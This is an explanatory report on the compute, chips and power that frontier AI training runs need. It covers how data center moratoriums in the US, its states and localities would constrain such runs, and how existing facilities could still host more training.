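# Frontier AI Training Without New Data Centers

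## What a frontier training run needs

Companies train the largest AI models in data centers, buildings that hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips and can draw as much electricity as a city. The largest data centers are all new. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI, the computing used to train a leading language model has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and developers have kept up largely by building new data centers. They may not be able to continue, because public opposition to data centers is growing and governments can respond with a construction moratorium, a temporary legal halt to building or approving them. How much training could go on without new data centers depends first on what a training run consumes.

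A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with a piece of text to predict what comes next. Training adjusts the parameters until the predictions are good. Engineers measure this work in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication. A model's training compute is the total FLOP used to train it, and a frontier training run is one whose training compute is near the largest of its time. This total normally covers only the final run and leaves out experiments, which can also take a lot of compute. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than the earlier GPT-4.5, although its final run was smaller.

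Training starts with pretraining, in which the model works through trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each one from those before it. After each batch of predictions, the software adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the errors. Next comes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as writing a program or a proof, a grader scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Generating these attempts takes a good deal of inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers. This part of reinforcement learning tolerates slow connections between chips far better than pretraining does.

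### From parameters to chips and megawatts

A rule of thumb gives the cost of pretraining from the size of the model and the size of its dataset:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training takes per parameter per token. Making a prediction takes about 2 FLOP, one multiplication and one addition. Working back from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about 4 more. Many recent models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only those active parameters count. Training a model with 2 trillion active parameters on 83 trillion tokens would take about 10²⁷ FLOP.

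The same total also follows from the hardware:

training compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds

Peak speed is the number of FLOP a chip can perform per second under ideal conditions. Utilization is the share of peak speed that a training run achieves. Chips fall short of their peak mostly because they have to wait for data from memory or from other chips. The usual standard of comparison is Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU), the type of chip used for most AI training. Its peak speed is 989 trillion FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. Because newer chips are faster, analysts often state capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total peak speed.

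Epoch AI estimates that Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP on 16,000 H100s over 72 days. Each chip therefore averaged about 400 trillion FLOP per second, a utilization of 41% of peak. The first formula gives a dataset of about 16 trillion tokens.

The reference run in this report uses 10²⁷ FLOP and lasts 100 days on H100s at 40% utilization. Each chip performs about 396 trillion FLOP per second, or 3.4 × 10²¹ FLOP over the 8.64 million seconds of the run, so the run needs about 293,000 chips. Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, gave a compatible figure in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, saying that a run of this size would need at least 200,000 GPUs, and likely more.

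A developer can use fewer chips by training for longer. About 80,000 H100s would finish the reference run in a year. Developers have reason to finish sooner, because training methods improve quickly and a slow run keeps using the ones it started with. Epoch AI considers runs of more than a year unlikely for this reason.

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone draw up to 205 megawatts for the whole run. Other processors, network equipment, power conversion and cooling add to that. The reference run needs about 350 megawatts at 1.2 kilowatts per chip, which requires efficient cooling, and 475 megawatts at a little over 1.6 kilowatts. Epoch AI allows 1.7 kilowatts per chip at peak, or almost 500 megawatts in total. Newer chips use less power for the same arithmetic. Training with 8-bit numbers also reduces the power needed, because the H100 runs about twice as fast on them.

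### The largest runs of 2026

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, comes close to the reference run. *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), the Italian version of a New York Times article, puts its training compute at nearly 10²⁷ FLOP and also gives figures for OpenAI's earlier models. The table adds Llama 3.1 and xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI listed as the largest known run before Astra. The last column applies the hardware formula to each model.

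| Model | Year | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed to finish in 100 days at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | less than 1 (one chip for 13 hours) |
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 5 × 10²¹ | 1 to 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 760 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 6,100 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 4 × 10²⁵ | 11,700 |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 146,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | nearly 10²⁷ | nearly 293,000 |

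Most of these numbers are outside estimates, because the large developers no longer publish the details of their training. When a company discloses too little to calculate a language model's compute directly, Epoch AI sometimes infers it from the model's benchmark scores, which is a rough method.

Some independent evidence supports the estimate for Astra. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained it on more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, identified the hardware as Grace Blackwell. Each of these GPUs has about two and a half times the peak speed of an H100, so 100,000 of them are equivalent to about 250,000 H100s. Epoch AI lists the same capacity from late December 2025 to March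 2026 for Abilene, the only Stargate site in Texas with chips running at the time. At 40% utilization, those chips would reach 10²⁷ FLOP in 117 days. The agreement with the estimate could still be partly luck. OpenAI has not published the length of the run, and its president, Greg Brockman, declined to discuss the model's size or architecture in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. But the estimate is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of ten.

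Between GPT-4 and Astra, training compute rose almost fiftyfold in three and a half years, or about threefold a year, slower than the fivefold annual trend for the frontier as a whole. One reason is that developers also need their chips for inference and experiments. By Josh You's estimate, when OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs in all, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would likely have tied up around half of them for three months. He told Transformer that this "would be pretty irresponsible", given the company's other needs. Epoch AI found that AI's power use divides roughly equally between training, experiments and inference. A developer that kept to this split would need close to 900,000 H100-equivalents in all to have 293,000 free for the reference run.

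### Why the chips sit together

In synchronous training, the standard method, all chips combine their updates at every step. The software divides a batch of text among groups of chips, and each group holds a full copy of the model. Each group computes a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that indicates how the parameter should change to reduce the errors on that group's share of the text. The groups average their gradients and make the same change to every copy before starting the next step. Without the averaging, the copies would become different models, so a training run cannot just divide its work among 293,000 separate machines and collect the results at the end.

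Traffic within a group is even heavier, because no single chip can hold a frontier model. In 16-bit form, 2 trillion parameters take up 4 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of 50 H100s at 80 gigabytes each. Training needs several times that space for gradients and other working data. Engineers therefore split each copy of the model across many chips, which exchange intermediate results many times within a single step.

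If each step of the 83-trillion-token run takes in 100 million tokens, the run has 830,000 steps, roughly one every ten seconds. At the end of each step, the groups have to combine gradients of about 4 terabytes. An internet line of 10 gigabits per second, far faster than most offices have, would need almost an hour to carry one such gradient. Larger steps would mean fewer exchanges, but Epoch AI notes that adding more text to each step brings diminishing returns past what researchers call the critical batch size.

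The cheapest solution is to put all the chips on one site, a location whose chips share a fast internal network. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the cost of communication as the reason AI clusters are typically in large data centers. But Google DeepMind has already trained models across several campuses, according to Epoch AI. Low-communication training, in which sites work alone for many steps and then exchange a combined update, further reduces the need for a single site.

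### Why growth has meant new buildings

Developers can raise training compute by using more chips, faster chips or longer runs. Epoch AI estimates that longer runs supplied about a third of the growth since 2018, but runs cannot keep lengthening at the same rate, and faster chips only partly offset the demand for power. It estimates that training compute grows 4 to 5 times a year, while the energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by 40% a year and run length grows by 26% to 50%. Dividing the growth in compute by the growth in efficiency and run length gives the growth in power. With middle values, 4.5 ÷ (1.4 × 1.4) is about 2.3, close to the 2.2-fold yearly growth in power that Epoch AI observed directly. If run length now grows by only 10% to 20% a year, as Epoch AI expects, power has to rise faster to sustain the same growth in compute. It forecasts that the largest single runs in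 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts, roughly ten to forty times the reference run. That forecast extrapolates demand and does not model in detail whether anyone could supply so much power.

Data centers have grown along with training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data center had the capacity of 80,000 H100s in August 2024, and that the record has since doubled about every seven months. In November 2026 the largest was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with an estimated 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The reference run would occupy about a fifth of it.

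Older data centers were a poor fit for this growth. When Epoch AI surveyed the sector in 2024, Northern Virginia, the largest data center hub in the United States, had nearly 300 data centers with a combined peak capacity of 5 gigawatts, an average of 17 megawatts each. The reference run needs at least twenty times that in one place. AI chips also use far more power per square meter than ordinary servers, and the cooling and wiring in many existing facilities would need extensive retrofits to support them (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). *Financing the AI Buildout*, the same paper, estimates that a new one-gigawatt campus costs about $41 billion, which implies $14 billion to $19 billion for 350 to 475 megawatts. About two-thirds of the money goes to computing equipment and one-third to real estate and power infrastructure, though the building may be the part that a company cannot get permission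 for.

Getting this much power usually requires a new grid connection or a deal with a power plant, and either can meet opposition. Epoch AI recounts that when Amazon contracted for up to 960 megawatts from a nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania campus, two utilities tried to limit it to the 300 megawatts it already bought, arguing that the arrangement let Amazon avoid its share of grid costs. When complete, Abilene will need enough electricity for the population of Seattle and more land than 450 soccer fields, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Developers can still build a gigawatt-scale site in about two years.

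### What large sites have meant for oversight

A run that needs hundreds of thousands of chips, a dedicated building and a city's worth of power is hard to hide. This is one foundation of compute governance, which means overseeing AI development through the chips, data centers and training compute it uses. Datasets, algorithms and trained models are harder to control because anyone who obtains them can easily copy them, while a chip is a physical object that only one party can use at a time.

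Sastry and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI and from several universities and policy institutes, attribute the appeal of compute as a means of governing AI to four properties. Large-scale training is detectable because it takes thousands of high-end chips and a great deal of power. Compute is excludable because a government or a supplier can keep chips from a particular buyer. It is quantifiable because an overseer can count chips and hours, and a law can set a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Its supply chain is concentrated because a few firms dominate the design of AI chips, their fabrication and the lithography machines that the factories depend on. They argue that these properties could let governments see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the means to do so, and enforce rules against reckless projects.

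Outsiders can already detect large AI data centers. Epoch AI tracks their power capacity and construction schedules using satellite images and permit records, without any legal power to inspect them. Chips are harder to find outside these large sites, because a satellite image of an ordinary office building doesn't show whether there are a few hundred GPUs inside. A government could still restrict chip sales, because only a few companies make the chips. Sastry and colleagues advise leaving small-scale compute out of such controls, partly to protect privacy, and they list better algorithms, better hardware and deliberate evasion among the limits of the approach.

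## What limits on data center construction forbid and allow

A ban on new data centers could stop only unstarted projects, or it could also halt half-finished buildings. It might or might not let owners put newer chips into an existing hall or bring in a second power line. These details matter because developers already have so much under construction. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reports that 38 gigawatts of capacity is expected to come online in 2027. A gigawatt-scale site takes about two years to build, so much of this capacity is probably well under way. If all 38 gigawatts served AI, they could power 75 to 110 reference runs at once.

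Under a permit freeze, a government stops approving new projects, but existing sites keep running and builders can finish projects already approved. Under a full freeze, all construction and upgrading stop, including work in progress. The statewide limits that US governors have imposed so far are permit freezes, but a bill in Congress would impose a full freeze.

### Grid queues and other physical limits

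Developers would face delays even if no government opposed them. Before a large data center can draw power from the grid, the grid operator has to check that its lines and power plants can serve the new load, and requests wait in a queue. In August 2026, the Texas operator, ERCOT, had more than 1,800 projects in its queue, according to the Texas Tribune (2026). The requests totaled over 474 gigawatts, more than five times the Texas grid's record peak demand. Governor Greg Abbott said data centers accounted for about 90% of that, or some 427 gigawatts. Developers can request power for sites they never build, so a queue is a poor forecast of construction, but the Texas grid clearly could not serve most of these projects any time soon.

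Sites may also have to wait for transformers, turbines and other equipment. *Data center energy constraints and moratoriums are mounting* (Korolov, 2026) reported in August that power and other constraints were delaying more projects than moratoriums were.

A developer can often pay to get around a physical limit, for instance by installing gas turbines on site or moving to a region with spare power. A full queue for grid connections does not affect sites that are already connected, so their owners can replace old chips with faster ones as long as each site stays within its power supply.

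### The federal bill

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont introduced the most sweeping proposal in March 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) classifies a facility as an AI data center if its owners or operators use it to develop or run AI models "at scale", which the bill does not define. A facility also qualifies, whatever its use, if its capacity or peak load exceeds 20 megawatts and it has either of two features common in AI hardware. One is the ability to deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack, the cabinet that holds the servers. The other is cooling that brings liquid to individual components or submerges them in it.

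Twenty megawatts can power roughly 12,000 to 17,000 H100s, at most 6% of what the reference run needs. Two standard eight-H100 servers in one rack, drawing about 10 kilowatts each, are enough to reach the rack limit. The Grace Blackwell systems used for GPT-6 Astra are generally liquid-cooled. Any site equipped for a modern frontier run would meet the definition several times over.

The bill treats "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites" under common control as one data center. If a fiber-optic link is enough to connect two sites, a company that trains one model across several distant campuses has a single data center under the bill. But the words "contiguous" and "adjacent" suggest that the drafters meant adjoining land, and a court would probably have to settle the question.

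Under the bill, "construction or upgrading of new or existing" AI data centers could not "commence or proceed" from the day of enactment, so builders would have to stop work on half-finished sites. The bill does not define upgrading, but its definition of a data center includes equipment such as server racks, so replacing old racks with faster ones would plausibly count. Swapping a broken chip for an identical one looks more like repair. Existing sites could keep using their current hardware, including for training.

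The moratorium has no end date. Congress would first have to pass one or more laws with these effects:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products for safety before their release.
- The economic gains from AI benefit workers, through policies that prevent job displacement and share the companies' wealth with the public.
- Data centers built or upgraded afterward do not raise consumers' electricity or utility bills, worsen climate change or harm the environment. They receive no government subsidy and create union jobs, and the affected communities have the power to reject them.

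One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. Meeting these conditions could take years, since Congress would have to agree on product safety, labor and energy policy. In the meantime, the Secretary of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each AI data center's energy and water use, among other things, and could issue subpoenas and conduct inspections.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced the House version in June, with nine Democratic co-sponsors according to Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). The bill has not become law, and the Associated Press judged it unlikely to advance in either chamber in a story carried by PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). If it has not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors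 would have to reintroduce it.

### State freezes

Maine's legislature was the first to pass a statewide moratorium. It would have applied to data centers over 20 megawatts until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, 2026, according to the Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud*. By June, 14 states had considered or were considering a moratorium.

New York became the first state with a pause on data center permits in force on July 14, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed Executive Order 62. The order pauses certain state environmental permits for building or expanding data centers that can use 50 megawatts or more. It exempts facilities mainly for manufacturing, medical care, education or specified research, and applications the state had already deemed complete. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that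 Hochul expects the pause to last about a year but that the order sets no deadline. The pause ends when a state agency finishes studying the industry's effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) notes that the order does not cover local permits, so even a very large project may go ahead if it needs only those. It also lists legal questions that could lead to lawsuits, such as whether a governor can suspend permit processing this way and what rights developers have once they have invested heavily.

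New York's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, with a limit of 20 megawatts. It would bar the state's environmental agency from issuing any permit to a larger data center for one year after the governor signs it. The bill exempts projects already under construction when it takes effect, as well as renewals and modifications of existing permits, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* that on December 2 the bill had not yet reached Governor Hochul.

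A freeze in Texas affects far more of the industry. The state has more data centers than any other except Virginia, and a quarter of the country's planned AI construction, according to Bickerton's *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (2026). On August 3, Governor Abbott ordered an audit of all data center projects in the grid queue before any more could move forward, as Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026) describes. In September he told the state's environmental agency not to issue permits to data center projects until they completed the audits. The August directive does not apply to data centers that already operate, according to Linklaters' *Texas hits pause on new data center grid connections*.

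In November, Texans elected Gina Hinojosa to succeed Abbott. During her campaign, she promised an "immediate moratorium" on "any new permits" until the legislature passed protections for residents. Among other things, she wants to end subsidies and make companies prove that households will not pay more for power or water. Hinojosa takes office in January 2027, so her moratorium is still a pledge. It could last longer than Abbott's, because agencies can finish an audit on their own, while her conditions need a majority in both houses of the legislature.

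Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asked the state's environmental regulator to pause permits, which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* calls a de facto moratorium. In Virginia, a state senator proposed a three-year moratorium in October. If it passed, it would matter more than any other state's moratorium because Virginia has so many data centers.

### Local bans and their effect so far

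Cities and counties have acted in much greater numbers. By August, most states had at least one that had moved to pause construction, according to Aton's *Coming to a county near you* (2026). Most of these measures are temporary, but voters in Monterey Park, California, approved a permanent citywide ban with 88% in favor, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. Memphis, where Colossus 2 is, chose a short pause over a one-year moratorium, according to BD+C's *Memphis opts for short-term data center pause instead of one-year moratorium* (2026).

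An October analysis reported by Tom's Hardware found that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three projects, totaling 2.3 gigawatts. That is about 6% of the capacity expected in 2027, but still enough to power at least four reference runs at once.

A developer blocked by a ban can often move to the next county, and some local governments lack the power to impose one. FOX 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance* reports that Hill County, Texas, withdrew its moratorium after developers sued. In Angelina County, the county judge, who heads its government, told residents that the county had no authority to stop any type of development.

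But the count probably understates the bans' eventual effect. It covers delayed projects, so it misses those that developers moved elsewhere or never proposed. Many of the bans are also recent, and data centers due to open in 2027 generally got their approvals before the wave of bans began. The analysis came out before the November elections, when places in ten states held 41 votes on data centers. Bickerton reports that voters backed a restriction or ban in the vast majority of them.

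### The case for and against a freeze

Local supporters of a freeze mostly object to the data centers themselves. Hinojosa accused the industry of "guzzling up all our water, guzzling up all our electricity" while residents had no say. Hochul's order rests partly on the principle that ordinary customers should not pay for grid upgrades for very large users. Bickerton cites an August poll of registered voters in Texas in which 57% opposed a data center in their community and 30% supported one.

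Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez share these concerns but also want to slow AI itself. Sanders called the bill a way to keep "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" from deciding the future (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Ocasio-Cortez pointed to surveillance and sexually explicit deepfakes when she introduced the House version (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

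Opponents argue that a freeze would mean fewer jobs, less investment and a weaker American lead in AI. In November 2025, less than a year before his own freeze, Abbott said the United States must stay "at the forefront of the AI revolution" and that Texas was the place to do it. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, responded to Hinojosa's pledge by saying its members will keep building, and President Trump has said he will work with states that want the projects, according to The Dispute Index's *Hinojosa's pause on new Texas data center approvals* (2026).

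The findings in the Sanders bill partly support the opponents' worry about competition. The findings cite Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as open to a pause or slowdown, but both men said other countries would have to do the same. The bill's export controls are meant to address this by making it harder to build data centers abroad with American chips.

### What each kind of limit leaves open

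The table shows how the main limits apply to five ways of getting more computing capacity. The entries for local bans are generalizations because every town writes its own rules.

| Limit | Replacing chips | Adding power to a site | Finishing sites under construction | Splitting a project into small sites | Building abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal bill (proposed) | Probably barred as upgrading | Barred | Barred | Barred for AI "at scale", whatever the size | No American chips for countries without comparable laws |
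| New York order (in force) | Open if it needs no new state permit | On hold at 50 MW or more if it needs a covered state permit | Open if the state permits are in hand or the application was complete by July 14 | Open below 50 MW per site | Open |
| New York bill (passed, not signed) | Open | Open if a change to an existing permit is enough | Open if work began before the law took effect | Open below 20 MW per site | Open |
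| Texas freeze (ordered August and September) | Open at operating sites | On hold if it needs a new grid approval or state permit | Open if approvals and permits are in hand | Permit stop has no stated minimum size | Open |
| Local bans | Usually open | Depends on the local rules | Usually open with permits in hand | Open in the next town | Open |
| Grid queues and equipment shortages | Open within the existing power supply | Slow, unless the site can generate its own | Open, but may wait for a connection | Easier where local lines have spare capacity | Open where power is available |

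Except for the federal bill, these limits generally allow companies to put better chips into an existing site. Adding power is harder. In Texas, a company that wanted to avoid the grid queue by running its own gas turbines would usually need an air permit, and Abbott has told the agency that issues those permits to stop. Power also limits the reuse of other kinds of buildings. SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has explored converting warehouses in Texas into data centers, according to a report that Bickerton cites, but a warehouse rarely has the power connection that thousands of AI chips need.

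Size thresholds give developers a reason to split projects. The reference run would need 18 to 25 sites of 20 megawatts each, or about 7 to 10 sites just under New York's 50-megawatt limit. New York's order would not stop a company from building these sites, though whether so many could train one model together is a technical question. Foley & Lardner warn that a site designed to stay just under 50 megawatts could later be covered by a 20-megawatt limit if Hochul and the legislature compromise.

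Grid rules make splitting a campus less attractive in some places. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, including Virginia, counts nearby facilities together, so a developer there gains little by dividing one campus into smaller sites unless they are spread out. In Texas, a 2025 law requires users of 75 megawatts or more to disclose project information and accept cuts to their power when the grid runs short, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. Smaller sites avoid those duties, but Abbott's stop on permits still applies to them.

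A company can also leave the country. State and local limits don't prevent this, although Korolov notes that many jurisdictions around the world have moratoriums of their own. The Sanders bill would prohibit exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for use in AI data centers, or for training or running AI models at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those that would end the moratorium at home. At first hardly any country would qualify, since the United States does not have such laws either. The ban would also cover shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a country, which would make it harder to gather chips that are already abroad into larger sites. But it applies only to hardware, so an American developer could still rent computing time in a foreign data center that already has its chips.

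## Getting more training from existing data centers

Every limit now in force allows existing data centers to keep running, and their chips could do far more training than they do today. A developer can give one run a larger share of its chips, train for longer, replace old chips with ones that do more work per watt, or use spare power and repurposed buildings. Companies already do all of these to some extent.

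### Reassigning chips

The world has far more AI chips than any single run needs. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) put the stock at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, with less than 2% of it at the largest site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* gives the newest figure, 20.2 million in operation at the end of March 2026, which is enough for 69 reference runs at once.

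Both figures come from chip sales in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database, and nobody knows exactly how many of the chips are running. The database counts chips on delivery and does not subtract retired ones. Most of its estimates could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. The figure of 20.2 million covers sales through 2025 and assumes that a chip starts running three months after its sale. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation took one quarter, but only 12 million if it took two.

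The stock has kept growing since March. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022, and Li gives a factor of 2.6 for a recent year in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. At those rates, 38 to 45 million H100-equivalents would be running in early December 2026, and the reference run would need less than 1% of them.

Much of this capacity is at large sites. In September 2026, the 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's estimates and construction projections suggest that at least nine sites could each host the reference run by early November, including Colossus 2, Abilene, Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana and Meta's Prometheus in Ohio. If SpaceXAI used all 1.5 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2 for a single 100-day run, the run would reach 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times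 the reference run, without new construction or a link to another site.

The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that train models on them. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but they rent much of it out. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers could use, whether owned or rented. The last two columns apply the hardware formula to those estimates.

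| Developer | H100-equivalents in December 2025 (90% interval) | Share needed for the reference run | FLOP if the whole fleet trained for 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19) | 17% | 5.9 × 10²⁷ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55) | 19% | 5.4 × 10²⁷ |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72) | 25% | 4.1 × 10²⁷ |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64) | 29% | 3.4 × 10²⁷ |
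| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million (0.55–0.70) | 48% | 2.1 × 10²⁷ |

These fleets have grown since. In May, Epoch AI expected OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple their computing power during 2026. At that pace, OpenAI would end the year with about 7 million H100-equivalents, and the reference run would use 4% of them. The last column is an upper limit that no developer could reach in practice, partly because the chips are spread across many sites and partly because they are already being used for other work.

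Final training runs use a small part of AI companies' compute. Epoch AI found that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and R&D, and that most of its 2024 research compute went to experiments. Google and OpenAI each give similar amounts of power to training and inference, according to *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper by Epoch AI and EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute. EPRI expects reasoning models, which produce long chains of text before they answer, to increase inference's share.

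A developer that wants a larger run can therefore take chips from experiments or from customers. Half of OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 870,000 H100-equivalents, enough for three reference runs at once without taking any chips from inference. But developers find better training methods through experiments, and Epoch AI estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. If a developer stopped all its experiments for 100 days and made no progress in that time, its next run would need about 35% more compute than otherwise. That loss is small compared with the gain from a run two or three times larger, but a company that did this for every run would soon be training with outdated methods.

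Taking chips from customers has a more direct cost. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone has almost exactly the capacity the reference run needs. At that price, 100 days would cost about $4 billion, although this includes part of Colossus 2 and Anthropic may be paying a large premium. OpenAI paid much less per chip in 2025, when it reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute for a fleet that averaged about a million H100-equivalents, or $1.70 per chip-hour. At that rate, the reference run's 703 million chip-hours would cost $1.2 billion.

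A developer that moves chips from serving customers to training can lose more in sales than the chips would cost to rent. Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. If half the chips it had at the end of 2025 were serving customers, each brought in almost $6 an hour, and moving 293,000 of them to training for 100 days would have cost about $4 billion in revenue. The true figure was probably lower, since Anthropic's fleet was growing quickly. According to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone. It could afford to move the chips once, though some of the customers it turned away might not come back.

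GPU-hour prices would rise under a freeze. They had already risen about 30% in 2026 by May, and in November Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) still described demand as greater than supply. Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* finds that demand for tokens is growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. With prices rising this fast, nearly all chips are probably in use, except perhaps for short stretches at night. Epoch AI's 2025 article on decentralized training had suggested that a significant fraction of the world's chips could be idle for long periods.

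Leading developers could also get compute that others now use. The five developers in the table probably had less than half of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest ran smaller companies' models, freely downloadable models, image and video generators, and the recommender systems that choose posts and ads on social networks. Leading developers can outbid many of these users, as Anthropic outbid SpaceXAI's own researchers for Colossus 1. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic held 20% of the world's compute and grew by a third more than the rest each year, they would have about 80% within five years. But if the total stopped growing, raising their share from 20% to 80% would give them only four times as much compute, which is about one year's growth at their recent pace.

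Moving chips between companies also takes time. OpenAI mostly rents under long-term contracts, so the same chips stay in its fleet for years, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. OpenAI can therefore easily move them from inference to training, but a competitor would have difficulty getting them. Chips spread across many small inference sites are also of little use for a synchronous training run unless the owner can connect the sites.

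### Training for longer

A developer that cannot add chips can get more compute from the ones it has by training for longer. GPT-6 Astra probably trained for 117 days, and the same chips would have done more than three times as much training in a year. But a run that starts later can use better hardware and methods. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) uses this trade-off to derive a formula for the longest run worth starting.

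Suppose a developer wants the best model it can have by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives it more days of training. Starting later gives it more compute per dollar, more efficient methods and usually a bigger budget. Call the yearly growth rates of these three g_H (hardware), g_S (software) and g_I (investment). A run of length T starts T years before the deadline, so each of the three is smaller by the growth it would have had in that time. The value of the run is then proportional to

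T × e^(−(g_H + g_S + g_I) × T)

The first factor rises as the run gets longer, and the second falls. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1 − (g_H + g_S + g_I) × T = 0, so the best length is

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The rates here are continuous, so each is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses growth factors of 1.37 for hardware, 3 for software and 3.5 for spending. Their logarithms are 0.31, 1.10 and 1.25, which add up to 2.67 per year. The longest worthwhile run is therefore 0.375 years, or 4.5 months.

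A freeze on new data centers would lengthen this limit, because developers with nowhere to put more chips would gain little by waiting for a bigger budget. Without growth in spending, the limit is 8.5 months. Epoch AI gets 8.6 months from nearly the same rates, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. If the freeze also kept new chips out of existing sites, only better methods would be worth waiting for, and the limit would be almost 11 months. The last row of the table covers a case Parshall considers, in which an international agreement slows AI research as well as hardware.

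| Situation | Yearly growth factors (hardware, software, spending) | Longest worthwhile run |
|---|---|---|
| Recent trends | 1.37, 3, 3.5 | 4.5 months |
| No growth in spending | 1.37, 3, 1 | 8.5 months |
| No growth in spending, no new chips | 1, 3, 1 | 10.9 months |
| International agreement limiting AI | 1.06, 1.5, 1.03 | about 2 years |

Extending a training run from 100 days to 8.5 months multiplies the training compute of a given set of chips by 2.6, but the net gain is only about 1.6 times. To finish on the same date, the longer run has to start 158 days earlier, with methods that are 1.6 times less efficient if software improves threefold a year. Extending the run to almost 11 months barely increases the net gain, because the older methods offset nearly all of the extra compute.

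Lengthening a training run reduces the number of chips it needs at once, but not the total chip-hours. Training on 293,000 chips for 8.5 months uses as many chip-hours as training on 757,000 for 100 days, so it takes just as much computing time away from experiments and customers. Extra months are most useful to a developer that has enough chips overall but can't get enough of them into one place.

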